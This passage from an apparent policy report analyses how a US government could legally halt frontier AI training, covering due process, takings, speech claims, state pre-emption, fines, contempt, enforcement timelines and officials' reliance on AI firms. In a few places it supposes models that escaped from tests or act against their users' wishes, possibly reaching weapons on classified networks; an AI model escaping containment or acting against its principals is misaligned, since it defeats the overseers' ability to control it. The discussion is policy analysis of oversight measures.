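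Lin saw no emergency in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install the next one, so it had time to hear the company first. Under section 4713, the D.C. Circuit accepted less than a prior hearing, holding that the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and then a fair opportunity to contest them. But on 18 August the same court ruled that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before labelling it a Chinese military company.

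In the test case, this ground would be strong if officials had been worried for weeks without telling the developer, but weak if the evidence had arrived that afternoon and they offered a hearing within a few days. Even a win might bring the developer little relief, because a judge could require a hearing but keep the chips off in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit took this approach with Hesai, sending its case back to the Pentagon but leaving the label in place.

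### Compensation for lost time

The government must pay for private property it takes for public use. A developer with 100,000 idle chips, each valued at $2 an hour, would lose about $100 million of computing time in three weeks, and would ask the government to cover the loss.

The Supreme Court has made such claims difficult to win. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sought compensation because a regional agency had stopped them from building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Court ruled six to three that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking. Judges instead consider how much money the owner lost, whether the ban upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of measure it was. A company would do badly on this test if its chips could do other work and it could finish the model three weeks late.

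An older case, *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), is even closer to an order to stop training. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close, hoping their miners would move to more useful work. The order lasted until 1945. The Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines.

The result might be different if officials took over the data centre for their own work or took the weights for government use, because courts treat a physical seizure much more strictly than a restriction. An indefinite pause would also be riskier for the government than a short one, since the Court suggested in *Tahoe-Sierra* that moratoriums of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. But a successful claim normally leads to a payment, not an injunction that would let the company resume training.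 The prospect of paying might still make a government hesitate before stopping a whole industry.

### Is training a model speech?

The First Amendment protects people who write computer code, at least some of the time. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that requiring a licence unlawfully restrained publication. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Judges may therefore find *Bernstein* persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

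Unlike Bernstein's program, model weights are not written by hand, and people cannot read them like source code. A developer has a better argument based on the choices its staff make when they select the text a model learns from and decide what character it should have. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to follow a written constitution that gives it what Amodei, quoted by the D.C. Circuit, called an "identity, character, values, and personality".

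*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) supports this argument. The Supreme Court recognised that a social-media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A developer does something similar when it assembles a model's training data and trains it to give some answers rather than others. But the Court did not decide whether a feed based only on users' behaviour is also expressive, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a choice left to an AI tool would still express any person's view.

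The government would describe training as a calculation that chips perform, rather than as speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where customers were engaging in prostitution. It saw no First Amendment problem because the state's objection had nothing to do with books. Officials could similarly argue that they were stopping a company from building a hacking tool, regardless of what other text the model might produce. Training is also less likely to count as speech than a chatbot's answers are, and even the status of those answers is unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's answers were speech.

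A court would most likely treat training as a mixture of speech and conduct, or avoid the question as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The justices assumed that the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app raised a First Amendment issue, and unanimously upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a law must serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. A three-week halt to test a model that had tried to escape would probably pass, but a ban on all more capable models, lasting as long as officials chose, would be much harder to justify.

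The government's stated reason for the order could change the standard a court applies. If officials objected to a model's political opinions, the court would apply strict scrutiny, a test the government rarely passes. It might also do so if they feared the model would explain how to grow a virus, since an explanation is speech even when it is dangerous. The order would be easier to defend if it were based on what the model does by itself, such as breaking into computers.

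A developer could also argue that the halt is a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it occurs, which courts presume to be unlawful. The government's best precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a trial judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. But the government dropped the case that September, after other publications had printed similar material, and no higher court approved the injunction. The judge could also read the finished article, whereas officials halting a training run would have to predict what the partly trained model might eventually produce.

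### Punishing a critic

A company can challenge an order without proving that training is speech if it can show that officials stopped its training run because of something its executives said. Lin and Katsas agreed that Anthropic's public statements about AI safety were protected and that the Pentagon's action had harmed the company, but they disagreed about the government's motive.

In the passage that Reason reprints, Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had still awarded it a $200 million contract in July 2025. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the contract term. Lin replied, in effect, that the restrictions had also been in force for two years, during which officials praised the company, and that nobody mentioned a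 supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Both accounts fit the dates. Katsas's account convincingly explains the exclusion he was reviewing, because a customer who cannot agree on terms will naturally stop buying. But it does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which was part of the case before Lin.

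A developer would find it very hard to prove that a rule stopping all training above the same threshold was retaliation for criticising the government, since competitors that had not criticised it would have to stop too. An order to one company is easier to challenge on this ground. Suppose models from three developers had escaped from tests and officials stopped only the developer whose chief executive had criticised the president. That company would have a good claim even if its model was dangerous, unless the government could show that it would have issued the order without the criticism. Evidence from the company's saved copies of the model would help to show that, particularly if officials with no quarrel with the company had collected it.

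### When a state gives the order

A governor does not need a federal statute, because states have a general power to protect health and safety. A company in California would instead contest whether state law authorised the order. It could still rely on the due process, takings and speech arguments, and would have two further grounds.

The first ground is pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also exclude the states from a subject altogether. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump responded that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but his order could not override a state law by itself. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not displace a state's law with a memorandum when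 Congress had not given him that power.

The voluntary federal framework for frontier models is also a weak basis for pre-emption, because it imposes no legal duties that a state could interfere with. A state would have more difficulty if a federal agency were already using the saved copies, because states may not regulate the federal government's operations. Congress could strengthen or end the pre-emption argument by stating in any new shutdown law whether states may go further.

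The company's other ground is the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate trade. It bars states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it excessively. California could probably still stop a training run inside California, since the order would treat local and outside companies alike and the danger to residents would be a strong reason for it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

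That law, however, applied to pork sold in California. An order to a San Francisco company to switch off chips in Texas would directly control work in another state. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down the part of a California law that made residents pay artists a royalty when they resold art in other states, holding that the seller's residence was not a sufficient connection. California could answer that engineers in San Francisco were controlling the run, and could order them to stop. The company might then hand control to its staff in Texas.

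### Drafting an order that would last

Congress could remove the biggest weakness of an order to stop training by passing a statute that explicitly covers training. The statute should also mention saved copies of models and internal use, so that no judge has to decide whether "deployment" or "facilities" includes them. It would need observable triggers and the same thresholds for every developer. If the triggers depended on what models can do, and not on the opinions they express, a court would be less likely to apply strict scrutiny.

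The surface-mining law offers a way to combine speed with due process. An order could take effect immediately, and the company could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. The halt could then end after three weeks unless officials produced new evidence. A law authorizing such orders should require the company to preserve its model weights, since destroying them would do permanent damage before a judge had ruled.

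Quick review by one court named in the statute would probably serve the government better than having Congress bar lawsuits altogether. The company would get an unclassified summary of the evidence, and the judges would see the full file. A bar might not stop every challenge, because the Supreme Court requires very clear wording before it will read a statute as excluding constitutional claims. Section 3252 already bars lawsuits when the Pentagon limits what it discloses, but Lawfare argued that this might protect only the decision to keep information secret and not the designation.

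Officials who had to act immediately under existing law could do some of this without Congress. They could record the evidence before signing the order and let the company respond the next morning. They should also write down why milder measures would not work, because Lin rejected Hegseth's statement that none was available when nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

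## How fast could a halt take effect, and what would make a company obey it?

How long a halt takes depends on how quickly officials can issue an order, how quickly the company carries it out, and how soon a court might suspend it. The table gives these times for seven routes. Figures marked "observed" come from dated events, sometimes in another industry. Those marked "inferred" are estimates based on the wording of a law or on a similar case.

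| Route | Decision to order | Order to effect | Challenge to first ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Observed: about 4 hours after a demand by phone, by Anthropic's account (June 2026) | Observed: under 5 hours | Observed: no ruling in the 7 days between Legion's lawsuit and the end of the controls |
| Defense Production Act order | Observed: 4 days for the limits on mask exports (April 2020). Inferred: hours for an order to one company | Inferred: hours | Inferred: 1 day or more, from the 1952 steel seizure |
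| Licence suspension | Observed: 3 days from the second 737 MAX crash to the grounding (2019) | Observed: immediate | Inferred: days to weeks |
| H.R. 9917 (AI Kill Switch Act) | Inferred: hours to days, once the bill is law | Inferred: hours for a model on the company's servers | Inferred: about 30 days, from Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit |
| EU interim measure | Inferred: several days | Inferred: hours to days | Observed: under 6 weeks from order to suspension in a competition case (2001) |
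| Ordinary EU decision | Inferred: at least 15 days for a request to withdraw a model, and at least 21 days for a fine | Inferred: days, depending on the Commission's deadline | Inferred: weeks to months |
| New legislation | Observed: 50 days for the TikTok law (2024) | Observed: 270 days | Observed: 7 months |

The TikTok law, which required the app's Chinese owner to sell it, passed unusually fast. It was introduced in Congress on 5 March 2024, and President Biden signed it on 24 April. Rep. Ted Lieu's H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee four months after its introduction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If that fails, he will be better placed to push it in the next Congress, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post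 in November. The power to order a shutdown would apparently take effect the day the bill became law, but the department would have another 90 days to write the rules requiring companies to be able to carry one out.

The powers that require the least process are the fastest to use, but they usually cover less. The Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter without public comment, a hearing or another department's approval, but the letter would only remove foreign staff from a training run in Texas. A new statute could stop the run itself, but only after months of drafting and votes. The main exception is Britain's emergency law, under which a minister might ban a training run the same day, though for no more than 30 days at a time. The Defense Production Act could be another exception, if a court accepted that officials may use it to leave chips idle.

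### Temporary restraining orders

A company that wants to resume work immediately can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge can grant one within hours, in extreme cases without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once, while the judge considers a preliminary injunction.

Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation on 9 March 2026 and asked for a restraining order the same day. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Judge Lin held a conference the next day and decided to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction. She wanted a fuller record and thought the government needed time to respond. The government filed its arguments on 17 March, Anthropic replied on 20 March, and Lin heard both sides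 on 24 March. She granted the injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. But Lin (2026) suspended the order for its first seven days, which gave the government time to appeal.

On that timetable, a developer that sued the day after a halt and won could not restart until the 25th day. If officials needed only three weeks to examine the saved copies of the model, they would have finished by then.

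A judge might act faster if a halt had left a company's chips idle. In 1952 the steel companies asked for a restraining order on the night President Truman seized their mills, and a judge refused it the next day. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear challenges under H.R. 9917, was slower in Anthropic's other case, taking 30 days to refuse to suspend the designation and 200 days to rule on whether it was lawful. Lin's final ruling took about five and a half months, after a further hearing on 30 July, according to Fortune (2026).

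The company also controls part of the timetable. Legion, the Anthropic customer that challenged the June letter, waited 11 days to sue, although it described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Finding the run and building a case

The times in the table mostly start when officials decide to act. Before that, they have to learn that a dangerous training run exists, and no federal law now requires a developer to tell them. They might hear about it from the company, an employee or a cloud provider. A data centre's electricity use shows that its chips are busy, but not what they are computing.

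In June 2026 officials could act within a day of Jassy's call because Amazon's researchers had already tested Fable. Outsiders usually can't test a model that is still in training. H.R. 9917 would require a company to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it, but a three-month training run could advance by another sixth of its length in that time.

Officials then need a written record that a judge will accept. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when they act before they have one. The department first gave Anthropic the memo behind the designation on 17 March, two weeks after Hegseth signed the decision, by attaching it to its court papers. Anthropic answered within three days. At the hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change its products without the Pentagon's consent, and that the department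 was auditing whether such a risk existed.

For a training run, the record could be fairly short. It would need to identify the saved copy of the model that officials tested, describe what the model did, and include a signed statement from someone qualified to judge the danger. Officials could write this in an evening if the tests were finished, but they might need days or weeks if they still had to obtain and test the copy.

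### Who receives the order?

A halt order is usually best sent to the developer, because its engineers know which computing jobs belong to the training run and can stop them without disturbing anything else. A cloud provider could close the developer's account, but that might also take down released models that customers depend on. The data center's owner may only be able to cut power to a whole hall, including other companies' machines.

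An agency order normally binds only the company it names, so officials in a hurry might send separate orders to each company involved in a training run. Under federal court rules, an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the named company break it. A cloud provider that received a copy of an injunction against a developer would therefore take a legal risk by keeping the developer's training run going.

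Officials would have to identify more recipients if several developers were training similar models. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a single export control for all models above a technical threshold, using a holding category for items not yet on its main list. Commerce would first have to set the threshold, so this would probably take longer than sending a letter to one company.

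### Pausing without losing the model

Engineers can usually stop a training run within minutes. The software finishes its current step, saves the weights and the other data needed to resume, and releases the chips. If someone cuts the power instead, the company loses the work done since the last save. With 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an hour of lost work costs about $200,000, which is small compared with the cost of the run. A sudden drop in a large data centre's electricity use can also disturb the local grid, so the data centre's operators may prefer to reduce power over several minutes.

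Officials also want an intact copy of the model, because it is their main evidence. H.R. 9917 would require a company to preserve the weights and the telemetry (the automatic record of what a system did). An order should also specify who may run the saved copy. Otherwise the company could stop training but let its staff keep using the model.

Someone must then check that the run has stopped. A steep fall in electricity use would be good evidence, but use would barely change if the company lawfully moved the chips to other work. Inspectors would have to examine records of which jobs the chips were running. H.R. 9917 provides for on-site inspections, but an is-informed letter does not by itself do so.

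### Would the fines be large enough?

H.R. 9917 would allow fines of up to $20 million for each day a company defied an emergency order. According to its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The maximum fine would be roughly 11% of that. If officials ordered the company to shut down every model it sold, it would lose far more by obeying than by paying the fine.

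The fine would matter more to a company deciding whether to continue a training run. If it defied an order for the remaining two months, it could owe $1.2 billion, about four times the cost of computing time for those months. The fine might still be worth paying for a model that put the company ahead of its competitors, since Anthropic takes in that much revenue in a week. But revenue overstates what Anthropic could easily afford, because it made an operating loss that quarter.

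Before the company has to pay, the department must hold a hearing and consider factors such as good-faith efforts to comply. Under the bill, a minor violation or technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company might try to use that clause to excuse a slow or incomplete shutdown, though a court would probably not treat open defiance as a technical defect.

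The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue for a company of stable size. But the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the limit is much lower relative to current revenue for a company growing as quickly as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it earned at that rate throughout 2025, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $168 million, less than it now earns in a day. The limit would rise sharply in 2027.

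Export law is more frightening because a person who wilfully violates it faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The civil penalty for each violation can be $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If Commerce counted 10,000 foreign customers as 10,000 violations, the civil penalties could exceed $3 billion. A judge might not accept that count, but a company would have to consider it. Commerce can also bar a company from exporting anything its rules cover, including chips for data centres abroad.

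Apple and Google also risked large fines under the TikTok law, which set a penalty of $5,000 for each American user who could get or update the app through their stores. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. Both companies removed the app in January 2025. President Trump told the Justice Department on 20 January not to enforce the law, but the companies did not restore the app until 13 February, after the attorney general had given them written assurances.

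### Contempt of court

If a company ignores an agency's order, officials can ask a judge to enforce it. H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security refer a violation, even one only "about to occur", to the attorney general, who could then sue. Anyone who disobeys a judge's injunction or restraining order risks being held in contempt of court.

Civil contempt is meant to make people obey. A judge can impose daily fines that keep growing, or jail an executive until the company complies. Criminal contempt punishes disobedience that has already happened. The $20 million limit in H.R. 9917 applies to neither, so a judge could set a daily fine high enough to outweigh the value of the training run.

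A company usually cannot defend itself against criminal contempt by arguing that the judge's order was wrong. In November 1946 a federal judge issued a restraining order against a coal strike. The United Mine Workers struck anyway, and the judge fined the union $3.5 million and its president, John L. Lewis, $10,000. Lewis called off the strike within days. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions and held that the union had to obey the order, even if the order was legally mistaken, until a court overturned it. The Court cut the union's fine to $700,000 on condition that it complied.

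### Obeying a doubtful order

A company that disobeys an agency's order can usually argue in its defence that the order was unlawful, but it might not find out whether that defence works until a criminal trial. If it loses, its executives could go to prison, whereas obeying an unlawful order would mostly hurt the company. A letter addressed to the company also makes it hard for executives to claim later that they did not know about the restriction.

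Anthropic's executives chose to obey in June, though the company wrote on the night of the shutdown that it disagreed with the decision. Spencer Fane describes the result as "functionally mandatory compliance" under a policy that the government calls voluntary. Fortune noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public by August. A company in that position has another reason to avoid a criminal investigation, because it would have to tell investors about one.

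Customers put less pressure on Anthropic to resist the order than they might have. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day suspension was longer than the outages for which customers usually get credits, but shorter than those that might let them end a contract. The firm now advises customers to demand lower fees, help with switching models and eventually a right to leave if the government takes a model offline. If those terms become common, obeying the next order will cost a developer more.

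Even then, a company would usually do better to obey the order and sue the same day than to defy it. A judge would consider the same legal arguments either way, but if the company obeyed, nobody would risk prison while waiting for the ruling. The company would, however, lose computing time while its chips sat idle.

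## Would a government that relies on AI companies be willing to halt them?

Legal powers matter only if officials are willing to use them, and many officials now use the models they might have to stop. The US government has acted against one developer but has resisted slowing the whole industry, partly because its armed forces, intelligence agencies and the wider economy have come to rely on AI.

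### Military and intelligence use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. That July the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it apply AI to national-security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that Claude then became the first frontier model the government approved for its classified networks.

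After Anthropic refused its contract terms, the Pentagon turned to other companies. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, calls American leadership in AI "indispensable to national security". Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that Congress knew almost nothing about the contracts except that they allowed all lawful operational use. Legislators therefore can't easily tell what the military would lose in a halt, or whether its contracts would let it keep using a model afterwards.

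The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial models for everyday work. It had 1.3 million users by the start of May, after five months, and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026). In September, more than 2 million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform on 31 August.

User numbers probably overstate how much the military depends on GenAI.mil. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox. Losing an office assistant like this would be a nuisance, but losing a model that runs inside Maven, the Palantir system that helps commanders combine intelligence and choose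 targets, would be more serious.

### Agencies that wanted Mythos

When Trump banned Anthropic's products in February, he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its units to remove them within 180 days. On 10 September, just after that deadline, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers. He expected the rest to move by the end of the month.

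Other parts of the government were seeking more access to Anthropic's technology. On 17 April, while the Pentagon was still calling the company a risk, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the NSA and NASA began using the model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let more agencies use it. In *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, Ferreira (2026) describes about six Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA. On 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were pressing for access to the model.

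Some officials who would help decide on a halt are therefore also customers of the AI companies. The director of the NSA, who decides which models fall under Executive Order 14409, runs an agency that reportedly uses Mythos for hacking. The Director of National Intelligence, whom the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult under the AI Kill Switch Act, oversees several agencies that use such models. These officials understand the danger better than most people, but they also know what their agencies would lose in a halt.

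The government may also lack the staff to judge a model's dangers for itself. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration has cut the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's staff by a third. The remaining staff would handle shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act. If they had to ask a developer's engineers how dangerous a model was, the developer would strongly influence the answer.

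### What a halt would cost

If the government stopped a training run, its agencies could keep using the models they already had, but they would get the next model later or not at all. If it instead stopped a model's service, agencies that used the model on the developer's servers would lose access immediately. The Pentagon's installed copies of Claude would keep running, so an order to the developer alone might disrupt the military less than it would disrupt a hospital or a bank.

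The economic cost would depend on how long the halt lasted and how many companies it covered. In autumn 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined total of more than $350 billion that year, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. His figure covers much more than AI, and it overstates the boost to the American economy because companies import a lot of the equipment. But a president who stopped all frontier training indefinitely would still threaten one of the country's main sources of investment.

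A three-week halt to one training run would hardly affect that spending. Companies plan data centres years ahead, and the developer could use its chips for other work in the meantime. Investors might worry more about whether the government would order another halt.

Concern about growth has already weakened a much milder measure than a halt. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government 90 days to review a model before release, according to the Brennan Center, but Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation. The final order allows 30 days. David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, reportedly helped persuade Trump to hold the order back, and dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. The Brennan Center also points out that some developers have donated to Trump or his projects and can appeal to him directly.

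### Falling behind China

American officials who oppose a slowdown usually point to China. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow AI development. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Later that month the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reports.

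President Biden's Pentagon took the same position. In May 2023, when some technology leaders wanted a six-month pause, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, said "No" to those who had "advocated for taking a knee for six months" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). A change of president might therefore make less difference than expected.

The officials are right that Chinese developers are close behind. In Anthropic's tests in June, China's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable did. If American companies stopped training for a year and Chinese companies did not, the United States could well lose its lead.

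That is a much weaker reason to refuse a short halt at one company. Michael told reporters that the leading developer changes every month, "maybe every week". If so, the Pentagon can wait three weeks for any one company's next model. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Amodei wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. He did not propose that the United States stop alone. The main difficulty with his proposal is that each country would need a way to check that the others had slowed down too.

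Officials' willingness to order a halt also depends heavily on why they are worried about a model. If they fear that criminals will misuse it, they can reasonably want their own side to have it first, but getting it before China does is not much of an advantage if they fear that nobody can control it.

### What June 2026 shows

Despite its reliance on AI companies, the government made Anthropic take two models offline in June. The order even affected one of the government's own intelligence agencies. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the agency's loss of access on 24 June, two days before Commerce relaxed the controls.

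Intelligence and defence officials have their own reasons to fear these models. The NSA had reportedly pushed for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in early June that he found the weaponisation of models concerning, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that month that frontier AI could accelerate cyberattacks as well as cyber defence. An agency that uses a model to break into foreign networks has a good idea of what foreigners could do with it, so relying on the model may make the agency keener to stop a public release.

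The order disrupted the government less than it would have a year earlier, because the Pentagon was already replacing Anthropic. In September Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. He claimed that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. He had been fighting Anthropic for months, so he had a strong motive to say this. But the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models within about six months, during a war, and it now has several suppliers that could take over if the government halted another.

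The June order therefore shows that the government will halt a company's released models for a few weeks when it has alternatives. The order is weaker evidence about a halt to training, which it did not restrict, and it shows almost nothing about a halt to the whole industry. If every developer had to stop at once, the Pentagon could not turn to another supplier for a better model.

### Would Washington pause the whole industry?

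Amodei's essay won unusual support from his competitors. Garekar reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated they agreed. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

On 14 September, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax". He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also insisted that he was not downplaying the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six companies, which does not require any of them to slow down.

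Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company can stop its own training whenever it likes, as he says, but it may lose customers to its rivals if it stops alone. If the rivals agree to stop together, they risk an antitrust lawsuit. The government could reduce the antitrust risk without ordering a halt by sponsoring a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.

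In Congress, Johnson wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety and warned that the country would lose to China if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session. Garekar found that congressional leaders agreed something should be done but had no firm plans. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a proposal for a pause nine days after Trump's call to Huang, but few of their colleagues have gone as far.

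Voters seem more willing than the government to halt AI development. In the polling that Frazier cites, half of US adults wanted a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey in October 2025 in which 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe or never developed. Gallup found earlier that year that 80% of Americans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

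But in the same Gallup survey, about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can hold both views, since they may want AI development to slow down while the United States stays ahead. A president could therefore cite the survey to justify either ordering a pause or refusing to. Most people have also never had to choose between a pause and an AI service they use at work, so their support might fall once a halt began.

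### When the government closed its own bomb plant

The US government has at least once stopped a supplier it could not replace. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, was the only place in the country that mass-produced plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owned the plant and a contractor, Rockwell International, ran it. On 6 June 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes. Late that year, the Energy Department suspended plutonium production there for safety reasons.

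Officials expected to restart production, but they never did. In January 1992 President George H.W. Bush cancelled further production of the warhead the plant had been supplying. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and the United States already had thousands of working weapons.

If AI training were halted, agencies could likewise keep using the models they had. But a plutonium pit lasts for decades, whereas a frontier model can fall behind its competitors within months. The Cold War was also ending when Rocky Flats closed, while American officials think competition with China over AI is intensifying. The case suggests that a government will give up a vital supplier when it has enough in stock and its main rival is not catching up, but American officials would probably say that AI meets neither condition.

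### Letting the government keep its models

Officials can make a halt less disruptive for themselves by exempting the government. In June, federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 before the public got Fable, as did selected operators of critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown.

European law has a broader exemption. Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever supplies them. The exemption mentions systems but not general-purpose models, so it is unclear what would happen if the Commission withdrew a model that a defence ministry was using. The ministry could argue that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If the ministry had its own copy of the weights, the Commission would have no practical way to make it stop using the model.

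Exempting government users from a halt makes sense if the danger is that criminals will misuse a model. The government can vet its own users, and some of them need the model to find and fix security flaws before criminals exploit them. An exemption makes much less sense if the danger is that the model will act against its users' wishes. A classified network might contain such a model better than an ordinary network would, but it might also give the model access to weapons and intelligence.

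A pause on public release that lets the state keep using a model does not halt development, because the developer can go on training the model's successor, and government contracts can help pay for it. The government would also have a capability that nobody else in the country could buy, which might tempt officials to prolong the pause. Other countries would have little reason to join in. The Chinese government, for example, would not see an American pause that exempted the NSA as much of a pause.

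A law halting AI development could let government agencies keep the copies of models they already have but ban further training on their behalf. An exemption for defence training would be much harder to limit, because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all have Pentagon contracts and could each describe their next model as defence work.
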